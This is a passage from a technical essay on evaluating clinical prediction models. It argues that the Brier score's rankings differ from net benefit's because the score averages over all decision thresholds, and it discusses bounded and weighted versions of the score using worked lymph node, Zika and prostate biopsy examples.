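The Brier score's reputation also benefited from the failure of a rival, the net reclassification index (NRI). Some researchers who found AUC too insensitive to new markers had adopted the NRI after its introduction in 2008. It counts the patients who move to a more appropriate risk category when a marker is added to a model, minus those who move the wrong way. Hilden and Gerds (2014), in *A note on the evaluation of novel biomarkers*, showed that poor calibration can improve a model's NRI. In a simulation, they could even "improve" on the model that had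 generated the data, as measured by NRI, without adding any information. No model can beat the true one on expected Brier score, because the score is strictly proper. Assel and colleagues describe one of Hilden and Gerds's comparisons, in which a "greedy" decision tree that overfitted its data had a better NRI on new patients than a "modest" tree, but a worse Brier score.

The Brier score still does not measure benefit to patients. In *Assessing the performance of prediction models*, Steyerberg, Vickers, Gerds and colleagues (2010) present it as a measure of overall performance, and advise researchers to add decision-analytic measures if doctors will use the model to make decisions.

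### Recommending clinical tools by Brier score

Some researchers went further and used the score to recommend tools for the clinic. In *Risk charts to identify low and excessive responders*, La Cour Freiesleben, Gerds and colleagues (2011) studied 276 women in their first cycle of in vitro fertilisation (IVF), who all took the same daily dose of a hormone that stimulates the ovaries. A weak response can lead to a cancelled cycle, and an excessive one can cause ovarian hyperstimulation syndrome. The best model for a weak response used age and the number of small follicles in the ovaries, and had a Brier score of 0.079. The best model for an excessive response used the follicle count and the length of the menstrual cycle, and had a Brier score of 0.158. They turned the models into charts that "may assist clinicians in individual dosage".

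A doctor choosing a dose has to decide what risk of overstimulation is too high, which depends on how much worse overstimulation is than a cancelled cycle. The Brier score doesn't account for this. The two scores are also hard to interpret on their own. If 8.7% of women responded weakly, a chart that gave every woman a risk of 8.7% would also score 0.079.

Assel and colleagues criticise *Accuracy of Zika virus disease case definition* (Braga, Bressan and colleagues, 2017). The study compared six official definitions of a suspected case with a new points score based on symptoms such as rash, itching and the absence of fever. Of its 659 patients in Rio de Janeiro, 138 (21%) had Zika. The table shows three of the official definitions and the new score. The last column is calculated from the sensitivity, the specificity and the 21% prevalence.

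| Case definition | Sensitivity | Specificity | Brier score | Share of patients misclassified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| European Centre for Disease Prevention and Control | 81% | 58% | 0.369 | 37% |
| World Health Organization | 76% | 64% | 0.338 | 34% |
| Brazilian Ministry of Health | 29% | 97% | 0.179 | 17% |
| New points score | 87% | 78% | 0.096 | 20% |

For the official definitions, the Brier score is roughly the share of patients misclassified, the result of treating "suspected case" as a forecast of 100% and "not a case" as a forecast of 0%. The new score misclassifies 20% of patients at its recommended cut-off, so its Brier score of 0.096 must have been calculated from graded risks. If Braga and colleagues had assessed it the same way as the official definitions, it would have ranked second to the Brazilian definition, which misses 71% of cases.

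Their recommendation may still be right. The new score has a higher net benefit than the Brazilian definition at every threshold below about 45%, although Braga and colleagues tested it on the same patients they used to develop it.

Assel and colleagues cite the large gap in Brier score between the European and Brazilian definitions as a sign that the score favours specific tests when a disease is uncommon. Whether this is a flaw depends on what the test is for. Braga and colleagues wanted a definition for counting cases during an epidemic, and they warn that an overly sensitive one makes complications look rarer than they are. If health authorities report 10,000 cases when there are 1,000, a complication that affects 1% of patients will seem to affect 0.1%. In their clinic, the European definition would have classified 50% of patients as suspected cases and the Brazilian one 8%, when the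 true figure was 21%. Neither is good for counting cases, and a doctor who wanted to avoid missing infections would have different priorities.

### The sensitive test and the specific test

Assel and colleagues tested whether the Brier score would mislead in ordinary situations where the better choice was clear. They calculated every result from formulas and checked it by simulation, without using patient data. Their main example is the lymph node decision described earlier, in which the disease has spread in 20% of patients. They compared test A (sensitive), test B (specific), treating everyone, treating no one, and several versions of a prediction model.

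A yes/no test doesn't give a probability, so one had to be assigned to each result. The first method treats a positive result as a forecast of 100% and a negative result as a forecast of 0%. Every wrong result then has a squared error of 1 and every right one has a squared error of 0, so the Brier score, which is their average, is the share of wrong results. The second method assigns each result the actual share of patients with that result who have spread.

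| Test | Risk after a positive result | Risk after a negative result | Brier score, results read as 100% or 0% | Brier score, results read as actual risks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test A | 32% | 2.4% | 0.4100 | 0.1386 |
| Test B | 71% | 12% | 0.1400 | 0.1169 |

Test B has the better score with either method, even though test A has the higher net benefit at a threshold of 5%.

The first method exaggerates the problem because it treats a positive result on test A as a forecast that spread is certain, when only 32% of patients who test positive have it. A strictly proper score should penalise a forecast that is so badly wrong, but no sensible surgeon would interpret test A that way. Using the actual risks shrinks the gap between the tests from 0.27 to about 0.02.

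It doesn't close the gap, though. For a yes/no test whose results are read as actual risks, the expected Brier score works out as

π(1 − π) − [π(1 − π)J]² / [t(1 − t)],

where J is the Youden index and t is the share of all patients who test positive. The first term is the score for giving everyone a risk equal to the prevalence, and the second is the variance of the test's risks. Tests A and B both have a Youden index of 0.45, so only t separates them. The product t(1 − t) is 0.59 × 0.41 = 0.242 for test A and 0.14 × 0.86 = 0.120 for test B. Test B therefore scores better because it divides the patients less evenly. With these two tests, that will be true whenever the prevalence is below 50%, and test A will score better whenever it is above 50%.

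A ranking of tests should depend on prevalence, as net benefit's does. If only 3% of patients had spread, a surgeon with a 5% threshold would do better with test B. Assel and colleagues object that the Brier score's ranking also depends on prevalence, but the score is unsuitable here because its ranking changes at a prevalence of 50%, however bad it is to miss a case.

Assel and colleagues' comparison of the two measures also contains a mismatch. Their net benefit for test B assumes that surgeons remove the nodes only after a positive result. But a patient with a negative result still has a 12% risk, and a surgeon with a 5% threshold who knew this would operate anyway. Surgeons using test B's actual risks would therefore treat everyone, which would raise the net benefit from 0.0979 to 0.1579. Test A would still be better, at 0.1689, but by the equivalent of 11 true positives per 1,000 patients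 rather than 71. Choosing by the Brier score gives this surgeon the wrong test either way, but it does much less harm if the surgeon knows the risks.

### Treating everyone is not a forecast

Assel and colleagues calculate Brier scores for two strategies that need no test. Treating no one scores 0.20, and treating everyone scores 0.80, which is worse. Yet for a surgeon with a 5% threshold, treating everyone is far better than treating no one.

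These scores come from coding an action as a probability. A surgeon with a 5% threshold would remove every patient's lymph nodes at a 20% risk, without believing that every patient's cancer has spread. The surgeon's forecast is 20% for everyone, which has a Brier score of 0.16. A surgeon with a 30% threshold would treat no one on the same forecast. Coding "treat everyone" as a forecast of 100% adds 0.8² = 0.64 to this score, and coding "treat no one" as 0% adds 0.2² = 0.04, which gives the published 0.80 and 0.20.

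With this correction, one of the paper's conclusions no longer holds. Assel and colleagues complain that treating everyone has a worse Brier score than a model that severely underestimates risk, which scores 0.1760. The forecast of 20% for everyone scores better than that model and also leads to better decisions at a 5% threshold.

But the correction leaves the critics with a better argument than the one they made. Since both default strategies can follow from the same forecast, a Brier score can't show which of them a model has to beat. Test B's score of 0.1169 is well below the 0.16 for having no test, but the test doesn't help a surgeon with a 5% threshold, who would operate on every patient with or without it.

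### A yes/no test and a prediction model

Another of the four scenarios compares the yes/no tests with a prediction model. Each patient's true log-odds of spread are −1.65 + z, where z has a standard normal distribution, which gives a prevalence of about 20% and an AUC of about 0.75. Assel and colleagues suppose that clinicians have decided they need a sensitivity above 90%. At a sensitivity of 95%, the model's specificity would be about 25%, compared with 50% for test A. Test A is clearly better for this purpose, even though its AUC is lower, at 0.725.

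One version of the model overestimates risk. At a 5% threshold, test A has the highest net benefit (0.1689), followed by this model (0.1583) and test B (0.0979). But the Brier score ranks test B first under either way of reading the results.

The rest of the Brier ranking depends on how the test results are coded. If test A's results are coded as forecasts of 100% and 0%, it scores 0.4100, far worse than the model's 0.1708. If they are coded as actual risks, it scores 0.1386 and beats the model, as it should. Assel and colleagues conclude that prediction models get better Brier scores than yes/no tests even when the test is clearly superior and the model is badly miscalibrated. But with actual risks, none of their miscalibrated models scores better than either test. The order of the model and test B hardly matters, because surgeons who acted on test B's actual risks would achieve a net benefit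 of 0.1579, almost the same as the model's.

They don't discuss a comparison that is more damaging to the Brier score. The well-calibrated version of the model has the same Brier score as test A, 0.1386, but test A has the higher net benefit at thresholds of 5%, 10% and 20%. This tie doesn't depend on an odd way of coding the test.

### Models that are wrong in opposite directions

For the last scenario, Assel and colleagues shifted the model's log-odds up by 1, down by 1 and down by 2, without changing how it ranked patients. A patient with a true risk of 20% would get a prediction of 40%, 8% or 3%, respectively. The table's figures for the share of patients treated follow from their formula for the model. The last row shows the forecast of 20% for everyone.

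| Model | Brier score | Share treated at 5% threshold | Net benefit at 5% | Net benefit at 10% | Net benefit at 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well calibrated | 0.1386 | 90% | 0.1595 | 0.1236 | 0.0716 |
| Overestimates risk | 0.1708 | 99% | 0.1583 | 0.1160 | 0.0423 |
| Underestimates risk | 0.1540 | 62% | 0.1483 | 0.0986 | 0.0413 |
| Severely underestimates risk | 0.1760 | 24% | 0.0921 | 0.0372 | 0.0076 |
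| 20% for everyone | 0.1600 | 100% | 0.1579 | 0.1111 | 0.0000 |

The model that underestimates risk has a better Brier score than the one that overestimates it, but a lower net benefit at all three thresholds. At the 5% threshold, surgeons using the underestimating model would leave 38% of patients untreated, including everyone with a true risk between 5% and 12.5%. With the overestimating model, they would treat nearly everyone, which is close to the best policy when missed cases are much worse than needless operations.

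The Brier score correctly rates the overestimating model's probabilities as less accurate. The two models are equally far from the truth in log-odds, but the overestimating model is further off in probability. When the true risk is 20%, its estimate of 40% is off by 20 points, while the other model's estimate of 8% is off by only 12. The overestimating model still leads to better decisions because its errors seldom move a patient across the 5% threshold in the direction that does most harm.

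The underestimating model has a better Brier score (0.1540) than giving everyone the same risk (0.1600), while the overestimating model has a worse one (0.1708). But at thresholds of 5% and 10%, patients would be better off if surgeons treated everyone than if they used the underestimating model, whereas the overestimating model would help slightly.

Shifting the log-odds back would turn both models into the well-calibrated one, so the choice between them matters only if doctors use the uncorrected risks.

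### The reverse case

The Brier score can fail both when a condition is uncommon and missing it is terrible, and when a condition is common and needless treatment is very harmful. For the second case, Assel and colleagues used a prevalence of 70% and a threshold of 80% to reflect the harm of needless treatment. One test has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 80%, and the other has these values swapped. The more sensitive test has the better Brier score (0.1090 compared with 0.1207 when the results are read as actual risks), but the more specific test has the higher net benefit (0.4400 compared with 0.3900).

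This is the cleanest example in the paper. With the sensitive test, the risk is 91% after a positive result and 23% after a negative one. With the specific test, it is 95% and 34%. A doctor with an 80% threshold would therefore treat after a positive result and not after a negative one with either test. The actions agree with the forecasts, and there is no coding problem to correct. Choosing the test by Brier score would lose the equivalent of 50 true positives per 1,000 patients.

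### Errors of the same size in either direction

For a given true risk, the expected squared error of a forecast depends only on its distance from that risk. *On misconceptions about the Brier score in binary prediction models* (Hoessly, 2026) gives the example of a patient whose true risk is 10%. A forecast of 0% has an expected score of 0.09 + 0.10² = 0.1000, and a forecast of 25% has one of 0.09 + 0.15² = 0.1125. Lower scores are better, so the Brier score favours the 0% forecast, which treats the event as impossible.

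The example comes from *The problem with the Brier score* (Jewson, 2004), a paper about weather forecasts. Jewson calls the 0% forecast a "disaster", because it rules out something that happens one time in ten, and regards 25% as not so bad. Which forecast is better depends on the decision, though many doctors would probably agree with Jewson. If the treatment threshold is 5%, the patient should be treated and only the 25% forecast leads to that, but if the threshold is 15%, the patient should not be treated and the 0% forecast gives the right answer. Jewson limits the argument to people who don't yet know what decisions they will face, and suggests that others may be able to compare forecasts by the quality of the decisions they lead to.

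Jewson proposes replacing squared error with a score based on the logarithm of the probability assigned to the actual outcome. A forecast of 0% gets an infinitely bad score if the event occurs. This deals with false certainty, but it wouldn't help the surgeon choosing between tests A and B. If the results are read as actual risks, the average logarithmic loss is 0.418 for test A and 0.393 for test B, so test B still scores better.

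### Scores from different groups of patients

Hoessly also warns against comparing Brier scores across populations, since the score depends heavily on how predictable the outcomes are. Suppose half the patients in each of three populations have a condition. If everyone's true risk is 50%, perfectly accurate predictions have an expected score of 0.25. If the true risks are spread evenly from 0 to 100%, the expected score is 0.167, and if every risk is either 0 or 100%, it is zero. Similar prevalence is therefore not enough to make two scores comparable.

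In a 2025 version of the paper, Hoessly simulated outcomes using risks of smoking and osteoporosis. With 1,000 people, predictions that matched the true risks of smoking had a median Brier score of 0.168. The osteoporosis predictions were 10 percentage points too high, but their median score was 0.064. Anyone comparing these scores would conclude that the biased model was much better than the perfect one. The IVF researchers' scores of 0.079 and 0.158 can't be compared either, because a weak response and an excessive one are different outcomes.

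A low Brier score doesn't guarantee good calibration. Hoessly compares two patients with true risks of 30% and 70%, who get exactly those predictions, with two patients whose true risks are 20% and 80% but who get predictions of 44% and 100%. The second pair's predictions are too high by 22 points on average. Both pairs have an expected Brier score of about 0.21, although Hoessly mistakenly gives 0.20 for the second. A perfectly calibrated model and a badly biased one can therefore get almost the same score.

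Chance also affects the Brier score, particularly in a sample as small as the IVF study's. When Hoessly simulated 300 patients with evenly spread risks and perfect predictions, the middle 95% of scores ranged from 0.144 to 0.190. Hoessly recommends reporting a confidence interval, comparing models only on the same patients, and including the score for a forecast equal to the prevalence. Hoessly still considers the Brier score a reliable relative measure when used this way, and would add net benefit to assess clinical usefulness.

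### What Assel and colleagues concede

Assel and colleagues object to using the Brier score to decide whether doctors should adopt a test or model, or which of two to adopt. They accept that it measures the overall quality of predictions independently of any clinical situation, and they have used it themselves to compare ways of coding variables early in a model's development. *Weighted Brier Score* also describes the ordinary score as insufficient for adoption decisions, even though its aim is to develop the score further.

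They also acknowledge that net benefit was likely to do well in their scenarios, because clinical judgement is "hardwired" into it. They stipulate that missing a case is far worse than treating needlessly, then calculate net benefit at a threshold that reflects that judgement. Its success in these scenarios is therefore weak evidence in its favour. The evidence against the Brier score doesn't have this weakness, because a surgeon who accepts the stipulated harms would be worse off following the Brier score.

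Assel and colleagues did not test the decision-analytic variants of the Brier score that Glasziou and Hilden proposed in 1989, which can penalise false positives and false negatives differently. They say that such a variant may well have good properties, but that nobody appears to have used one in practice. Flores and colleagues later reproduced Assel and colleagues' scenarios with a Brier score restricted to clinically relevant thresholds, and its rankings closely followed those of net benefit at a 5% threshold.

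## The defence of the Brier score as an average over decisions

Assel and colleagues judged the Brier score against decisions at particular thresholds. Defenders reply that the score already evaluates decisions, because it equals twice the expected loss averaged over every cost proportion from 0 to 1. On this view, the wrong lymph node test scored better because the average includes thresholds that no surgeon would use.

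### From squared error to decision loss

The proof needs only one patient at a time. Suppose a model gives a patient a risk of p, and doctors treat whenever p is at least their threshold c. If the patient does not have the condition, doctors with thresholds up to p treat needlessly, at a cost of c. Averaged over all thresholds from 0 to 1, the loss is

∫₀ᵖ c dc = p²/2.

If the patient has the condition, doctors with thresholds above p miss it, at a cost of 1 − c. The average loss is then

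∫ₚ¹ (1 − c) dc = (1 − p)²/2.

Both results are half the squared error of the prediction. Averaging over all patients gives

BS = 2 ∫₀¹ R(c) dc.

The proof also shows why the error is squared. If a patient without the condition gets a prediction of 40% instead of 20%, the range of thresholds that lead to needless treatment is twice as wide. The average loss within that range is also twice as high, so the total loss is four times as large.

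The identity holds whether or not the model is calibrated. R(c) is the loss when doctors act as if the predictions were correct, whereas Hand's H measure assumes that each model is used at its best cut-off. The Brier score therefore penalises miscalibration for the bad decisions it causes.

For a patient whose true risk is q, a prediction of p leads to the wrong decision only at thresholds between p and q. The wrong decision at threshold c adds |q − c| to the expected loss, and averaging this over all thresholds gives (p − q)²/2. In Jewson's example, where the true risk is 10%, a forecast of 0% leads doctors with thresholds below 10% to the wrong decision, and a forecast of 25% does the same for those with thresholds between 10% and 25%. The 0% forecast gets the better Brier score because the second range is wider.

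Hoessly considers closeness to the true probabilities first and clinical consequences as a separate, second step. The identity shows that the two are related, because the squared distance from the true probability also measures consequences, averaged over all thresholds.

### Where the identity comes from

Meteorologists weighed forecasts by their consequences long before medical statisticians did. Flores and colleagues trace the usual model to a 1922 paper by Anders Ångström on weather warnings. In this model, someone can pay a cost C for protection or risk a larger loss L if bad weather comes, and should pay when the probability of bad weather is at least C/L. In medicine, C is the burden of treatment and L is the harm of untreated disease. Compared with perfect foresight, a false positive adds a loss of C and a false negative adds a loss of L − C, so the cost proportion c is C/L. Brier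 used this model in a 1955 paper with J. C. Thompson on the economic value of forecasts.

Richardson's *Predictability and economic value* uses the same model to study how the benefit of a forecast varies between users. Richardson notes that the model assumes users can put numbers on the consequences and care only about their average expense over the long run. The second assumption suits a hospital better than a patient who faces the decision only once.

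In *Admissible Probability Measurement Procedures* (1966), Shuford, Albert and Massengill studied exams in which students state how probable they think each answer is. They wanted scoring systems under which students maximise their expected score only by reporting their honest beliefs. Flores and colleagues credit them with the first mathematical connection between such scores and decision losses.

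Schervish generalised the connection in *A general method for comparing probability assessors* (1989). Take any proper score that gives no penalty to a forecast of 0% or 100% that turns out to be right. Schervish's result is that such a score equals

∫₀¹ R(c) w(c) dc

for some weight function w. If w is positive at practically every threshold, the score is strictly proper. Choosing a proper score therefore means choosing how much each threshold matters. The share of patients misclassified at a 50% cut-off puts all the weight on c = 0.5, and the Brier score gives every c the same weight.

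Published versions of the identity differ by a factor of 2. Flores and colleagues leave the factor out when they state the theorem, but it appears at the end of their proof of a more general version. *Weighted Brier Score*, by Kehao Zhu, Yingye Zheng and Gary Chan, redefines the Brier score as half its usual value. Neither choice affects which of two models scores better.

### Why the Brier score prefers test B

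The identity makes it possible to see exactly where the Brier score went wrong on tests A and B. Among 1,000 patients, test A leads to 400 false positives and 10 false negatives, and test B to 40 and 100. If surgeons always act on the result, the expected losses are

test A: 0.400c + 0.010(1 − c) = 0.01 + 0.39c,

test B: 0.040c + 0.100(1 − c) = 0.10 − 0.06c.

The two lines cross at c = 0.20. Test A is better below that threshold and test B above it, so 80% of the Brier score's weight lies where test B is better. Test B's advantage also grows to 0.36 as c approaches 1, while test A's is never more than 0.09. The average loss over all thresholds is 0.205 for test A and 0.070 for test B. Doubling these averages gives the Brier scores of 0.41 and 0.14 that Assel and colleagues reported.

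Each loss is linear in c, so its average over c from 0 to 1 equals its value at c = 0.5. The Brier score of a yes/no test coded as 0% or 100% therefore weights a missed cancer and a needless dissection equally, although Assel and colleagues had stipulated that the two were not equally bad.

Averaging only over thresholds from 5% to 20% reverses the order, with an average loss of 0.0588 for test A and 0.0925 for test B. If surgeons instead act on the actual risks after each result, test B's loss falls to 0.0799 because those with thresholds below 12% would treat everyone, but test A is still better.

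Assel and colleagues were right that choosing by the ordinary Brier score gives this surgeon the wrong test, but the error comes from the range of thresholds over which the score is averaged, not from the use of squared error.

### When an average is the right target

Averaging over thresholds makes sense when nobody knows which threshold doctors will use. A model's developers may not know every decision it will inform, and clinicians often disagree about the threshold even for one decision. For ADNEX, they named thresholds from 5% to 40%. A result at a single threshold would then be precise but relevant to only some of the model's users.

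Patients' thresholds can also differ. Zhu and colleagues imagine a cancer operation that younger patients would accept at a 10% risk of progression and older patients only at 20%, because younger patients have more years to gain. At a predicted risk of 15%, only the younger patients should have the operation. If w describes how thresholds vary among patients, the weighted average of R(c) is meant to be the loss across the whole population.

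This interpretation assumes that patients' thresholds are unrelated to their risks and outcomes, which the example used to defend it may violate. R(c) is the loss if every patient has threshold c, so averaging it over thresholds gives the population's loss only under that assumption. If older patients have both higher thresholds and higher risks, the average includes combinations of threshold and risk that rarely occur. Analysing older and younger patients separately would avoid the problem.

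Even where averaging is appropriate, the ordinary Brier score's average is hard to defend in medicine. Half its weight is on thresholds above 50%, where needless treatment counts as worse than a missed case, and only 15% is on thresholds from 5% to 20%. The argument from uncertainty supports averaging over the much narrower range of thresholds that doctors might use.

### Log loss gives more weight to extreme thresholds

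The logarithmic score that Jewson recommended, often called log loss, is another average of the same kind. Its weight function is 1/[c(1 − c)]. For a patient with the condition,

∫ₚ¹ (1 − c) × 1/[c(1 − c)] dc = ∫ₚ¹ (1/c) dc = −ln p,

and the same calculation for a patient without the condition gives −ln(1 − p). These are the usual penalties of log loss.

Log loss gives a threshold of 1% about 25 times the weight of a threshold of 50%. Its weights are equal on the log-odds scale, so the range from 1% to 10% counts about as much as the range from 10% to 54%. Flores and colleagues recommend log loss where one type of error is often far worse than the other, and the Brier score where the trade-offs are more moderate.

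This changes the comparison between tests A and B, but not enough to favour test A. When surgeons use the actual risks, test A is better at thresholds from 2.4% to 20%, and test B from 20% to 71%. Those ranges are 18 and 51 percentage points wide, but they have the same width on the log-odds scale. Test B still has the better log loss because its advantage in its range is larger than test A's. Log loss also adds weight at both ends, giving thresholds near 99% as much weight as those near 1%. A surgeon who worries only about missed cancers needs a score that weights the two ends differently.

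### Clipping predictions to a clinical range

Flores and colleagues propose a simple way to do this. Doctors or patients supply the lowest and highest plausible thresholds, a and b, and the analyst averages the loss between them. This "bounded" Brier score doesn't require computing the loss at each threshold. The analyst moves every prediction below a up to a and every prediction above b down to b, which is known as clipping. Write p* for the clipped prediction, and y* for the clipped outcome, which is b for patients with the condition and a for those without. Then

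average loss from a to b = [mean of (y − p*)² − mean of (y − y*)²] / [2(b − a)].

(This includes the factor of 2 that their statement of the theorem omits.) The second term subtracts the error that clipping gives even a perfect forecast.

Test A illustrates the calculation for a range of 5% to 20%. A positive result, coded as 100%, becomes 20%, and a negative result becomes 5%. Correct results contribute nothing after the subtraction. Each false positive contributes 0.20² − 0.05² = 0.0375, and each false negative contributes 0.95² − 0.80² = 0.2625. The average loss is (0.400 × 0.0375 + 0.010 × 0.2625)/0.30 = 0.0588, as before.

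Clipping removes differences between predictions that could not affect a decision. All predictions above 20% count the same, since every doctor with a threshold in the range would treat. The drawback is that the bounded score, like net benefit, is proper but not strictly proper. Hoessly counts strict propriety among the features that distinguish the Brier score from measures of clinical consequences.

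Flores and colleagues re-ran the lymph node scenarios with a million simulated patients. Their bounded scores, in the last column, are twice the average loss.

| Strategy | Brier score | Net benefit at 5% | Net benefit at 20% | Bounded Brier score, 5–20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test A (sensitive) | 0.41 | 0.17 | 0.09 | 0.12 |
| Model labelled "underestimating" | 0.15 | 0.16 | 0.06 | 0.16 |
| Model labelled "well calibrated" | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.05 | 0.17 |
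| Model labelled "overestimating" | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.03 | 0.18 |
| Treat everyone | 0.80 | 0.16 | 0.00 | 0.20 |
| Test B (specific) | 0.14 | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.18 |
| Model labelled "severely underestimating" | 0.18 | 0.09 | 0.01 | 0.29 |
| Treat no one | 0.20 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.35 |

The rows are in order of net benefit at a 5% threshold. The bounded score gives the same order, except that treating everyone falls behind test B because it does so badly at thresholds near 20%. Test A moves from second last on the ordinary Brier score to first on the bounded score.

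However, there seems to be an error in the models in the middle of the table. The "well calibrated" model has a worse Brier score than the "underestimating" one, which shouldn't happen with a strictly proper score and a million patients. In Assel and colleagues' original results, the well-calibrated model has the best Brier score of the four. Converting their published net benefits into losses gives average losses over the 5–20% range of about 0.077 for the well-calibrated model, 0.088 for the overestimating one and 0.100 for the underestimating one. The bounded score therefore corrects the ordinary score's ranking of the underestimating model above the overestimating one, although the re-run doesn't show this.

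In a separate example on breast cancer, Flores and colleagues compare four models over thresholds from 1.66% to 3%, and three of them tie on the bounded score. They do not explain the tie. If they did not divide the scores by the width of the range, which is only 0.0134, the scores may be too small to tell apart. Even treating everyone would then score at most about 2 × 0.0134 × 0.0233 = 0.0006, so rounding could easily hide real differences between models. The three models could also tie if nearly every woman's predicted risk fell on the same side of the range in all three, in which case doctors would make the same decisions with any of them.

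Flores and colleagues suggest scaling the bounded score against a forecast equal to the prevalence, as some papers do with the ordinary Brier score. In the lymph node example, that forecast is 20% for everyone. Every surgeon with a threshold below 20% would therefore treat everyone, at an average loss of 0.10 over the range. Test A removes 41% of this loss. Test B removes 20% if surgeons use its actual risks, and under 8% if they just act on the result. Scaling also solves a problem from the previous section, that the Brier score can't show which default strategy a test has to beat. At each threshold, a doctor who acts on the prevalence will choose the better of treating everyone and treating no one.

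### Averaging losses or averaging net benefits

Analysts could also average net benefit over the same range, but this would give extra weight to high thresholds, because losses are divided by 1 − c to convert them into net benefit. From 5% to 20%, the factor 1/(1 − c) rises only from 1.05 to 1.25, so averaging net benefit instead of loss seldom changes which model ranks first, but it can make a large difference over a wide range.

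Flores and colleagues prefer averaging expected loss to averaging net benefit because of what each assumes is the same for everyone. Averaging net benefit assumes that treating a true case is worth the same to everyone, and that people differ only in how much they mind needless treatment. Averaging expected loss assumes that untreated disease is equally bad for everyone, and that people differ in how burdensome they find the treatment. The second assumption seems more natural for a treatment with lasting side effects, since someone who dreads them presumably also gains less when the treatment works.

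The two scales still contain the same information. Stretching the horizontal axis of a decision curve so that each threshold c takes up space in proportion to 1 − c makes the area between the curve and a horizontal line at the prevalence equal to the total loss, which is half the Brier score. On a logarithmic axis, the area between the same curve and line is the log loss.

### Weighting thresholds by a Beta distribution

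Zhu and colleagues keep all the thresholds but give the plausible ones more weight. The penalty for a patient with a predicted risk of p is

∫₀ᵖ c w(c) dc if the patient does not have the condition,

∫ₚ¹ (1 − c) w(c) dc if the patient does.

They use a Beta distribution for w, as Hand did for the H measure, but apply the threshold to the model's own predictions. The weighted score therefore reflects calibration as well as ranking. It is also still strictly proper, because a Beta distribution gives some weight to every threshold between 0 and 1.

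A more obvious repair would multiply the squared errors of patients with the condition by one number and those of patients without it by another. Zhu and colleagues reject an earlier proposal of this kind because its weights don't correspond to the harms of decisions. Weighting errors this way also gives the best expected score to a prediction that differs from the patient's true risk. If errors on patients with the condition count seven times as much, the best prediction for a patient whose true risk is 12.5% is 50%.

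They suggest choosing w by showing doctors a set of patients with predicted risks and asking whom they would treat. The answers indicate each doctor's threshold, and the spread of thresholds gives the weight function. For example, Beta(2,8) and Beta(3,15) both peak at 12.5%, the threshold at which a missed case is considered seven times as bad as a false positive, but Beta(3,15) is narrower.

Two sets of simulated models show the effect of the weights. Half the patients have the disease, and the weights follow a Beta(2,5) distribution, which peaks at 20%.

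| Model | Half the Brier score | Weighted Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Calibrated model 1 | 0.078 | 0.096 |
| Calibrated model 2 | 0.078 | 0.073 |
| Too extreme for risks above 50% | 0.107 | 0.108 |
| Too extreme for risks below 50% | 0.107 | 0.123 |

Models 1 and 2 also have the same AUC, 0.831, but their ROC curves cross. Model 2 has the higher net benefit at a 30% threshold, 0.384 against 0.327, and only the weighted score also ranks it above Model 1. The other two models are versions of one calibrated model, one with its high risks raised and the other with its low risks lowered. The ordinary score penalises these errors equally. The weighted score hardly penalises the first, because few doctors have thresholds at which that error would change a decision.

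A third example uses data on 1,612 men whose doctors were monitoring their prostate cancer with repeated biopsies. A model predicts high-grade cancer at the next biopsy, so that men at low risk can skip it. Zhu and colleagues trained one model on the real biopsy results and another on results to which they had added errors, as if from less accurate clinics. They also gave the second model an extra simulated predictor. The last row gives net benefit as needless biopsies avoided, minus seven for each missed cancer.

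| Measure | Trained on real results | Trained on inaccurate results, with extra predictor |
|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.76 | 0.78 |
| Cancers observed for each one predicted | 1.0 | 0.73 |
| Half the Brier score | 0.076 | 0.078 |
| Weighted Brier score, Beta(2,8) | 0.088 | 0.096 |
| Weighted Brier score, Beta(3,15) | 0.084 | 0.095 |
| Net benefit at 12.5%, in biopsies avoided | 0.16 | 0.037 |

The second model ranks men better, and so has the higher AUC, but it overestimates their risk, so using it would send many of them for biopsies they could skip. The other model has clearly better weighted scores and net benefit. Its ordinary Brier score is also better, but by a margin small enough to be due to chance. Here the weighting strengthens a conclusion that the ordinary score already suggested.

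### How much the choice of weight matters

Zhu and colleagues say that the weights need only be broadly consistent with clinical judgement, because Beta(2,8) and Beta(3,15) ranked their prostate models in the same order. Tests A and B don't support this. The table gives each test's average loss under four weightings, when surgeons act on the actual risk after each result.

| Weight on thresholds | Test A | Test B |
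|---|---|---|
| Equal from 0 to 100% (half the Brier score) | 0.069 | 0.058 |
| Beta(2,8) | 0.080 | 0.077 |
| Beta(3,15) | 0.073 | 0.080 |
| Equal from 5% to 20% | 0.059 | 0.080 |

The two Beta distributions both peak at a threshold of 12.5% but lead to different choices of test. Beta(2,8) puts 44% of its weight above 20%, where test B is better, while Beta(3,15) puts 31% there. A doctor's best guess of 12.5% is therefore not enough to choose between the tests. Flores and colleagues, who prefer a simple range to a Beta distribution, add that the peak may be a worse summary of expert opinion than the mean.

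A range of thresholds is easier to explain, but the choice of endpoints also affects the ranking. When test results are coded as 0% or 100%, the loss changes linearly with the threshold, so the bounded score ranks yes/no tests by their losses at the midpoint of the range. For a range of 5% to 20%, the midpoint is 12.5% and test A ranks higher. If one cautious surgeon persuaded the others to extend the range to 40%, the midpoint would be 22.5% and test B would rank higher.

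A single average can also hide a point within the range of thresholds where the models' curves cross. The rule-in and rule-out models from earlier sections have ordinary Brier scores of 0.100 and 0.136, which favour the rule-in model. Over thresholds from 5% to 10%, their average losses are 0.051 and 0.037, so the bounded score correctly favours the rule-out model. From 5% to 20%, the averages are 0.060 and 0.057, so the rule-out model is still narrowly better on average. But the curves cross at about 14%. At a threshold of 5%, the rule-out model is better by the equivalent of 13 true positives per 1,000 patients, and at 20% the rule-in model is better by 18. A hospital that adopted the rule-out model because of its average would have the worse model for every doctor with a threshold above about 14%.

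The same thing happens in the re-run of the lymph node scenarios. Treating everyone is better than acting on test B's result when the threshold is below about 12%, and worse when it is above. Flores and colleagues see the disagreement between net benefit at 5% and their bounded score as a reason to take uncertainty about the threshold seriously. That is fair if the surgeon's threshold is uncertain, but a surgeon who knows it is 5% should ignore the average.

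### What the repairs concede

Adopting either repair means accepting the critics' central claim that a measure of clinical usefulness has to reflect the harms of errors in the decision at hand. Much of the ordinary Brier score's appeal was that analysts could calculate it without consulting a doctor, but the bounded score requires the same range of thresholds as a decision curve, and the weighted score requires a whole distribution of thresholds. As the range narrows to a single threshold, the bounded score becomes the expected loss at that threshold, which ranks models as net benefit does.

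Assel and colleagues presented their results as a case for net benefit over the Brier score, but the rankings reversed because they compared an average over all thresholds with results at a few chosen ones. Over the same range of thresholds, squared error and net benefit give nearly the same rankings.

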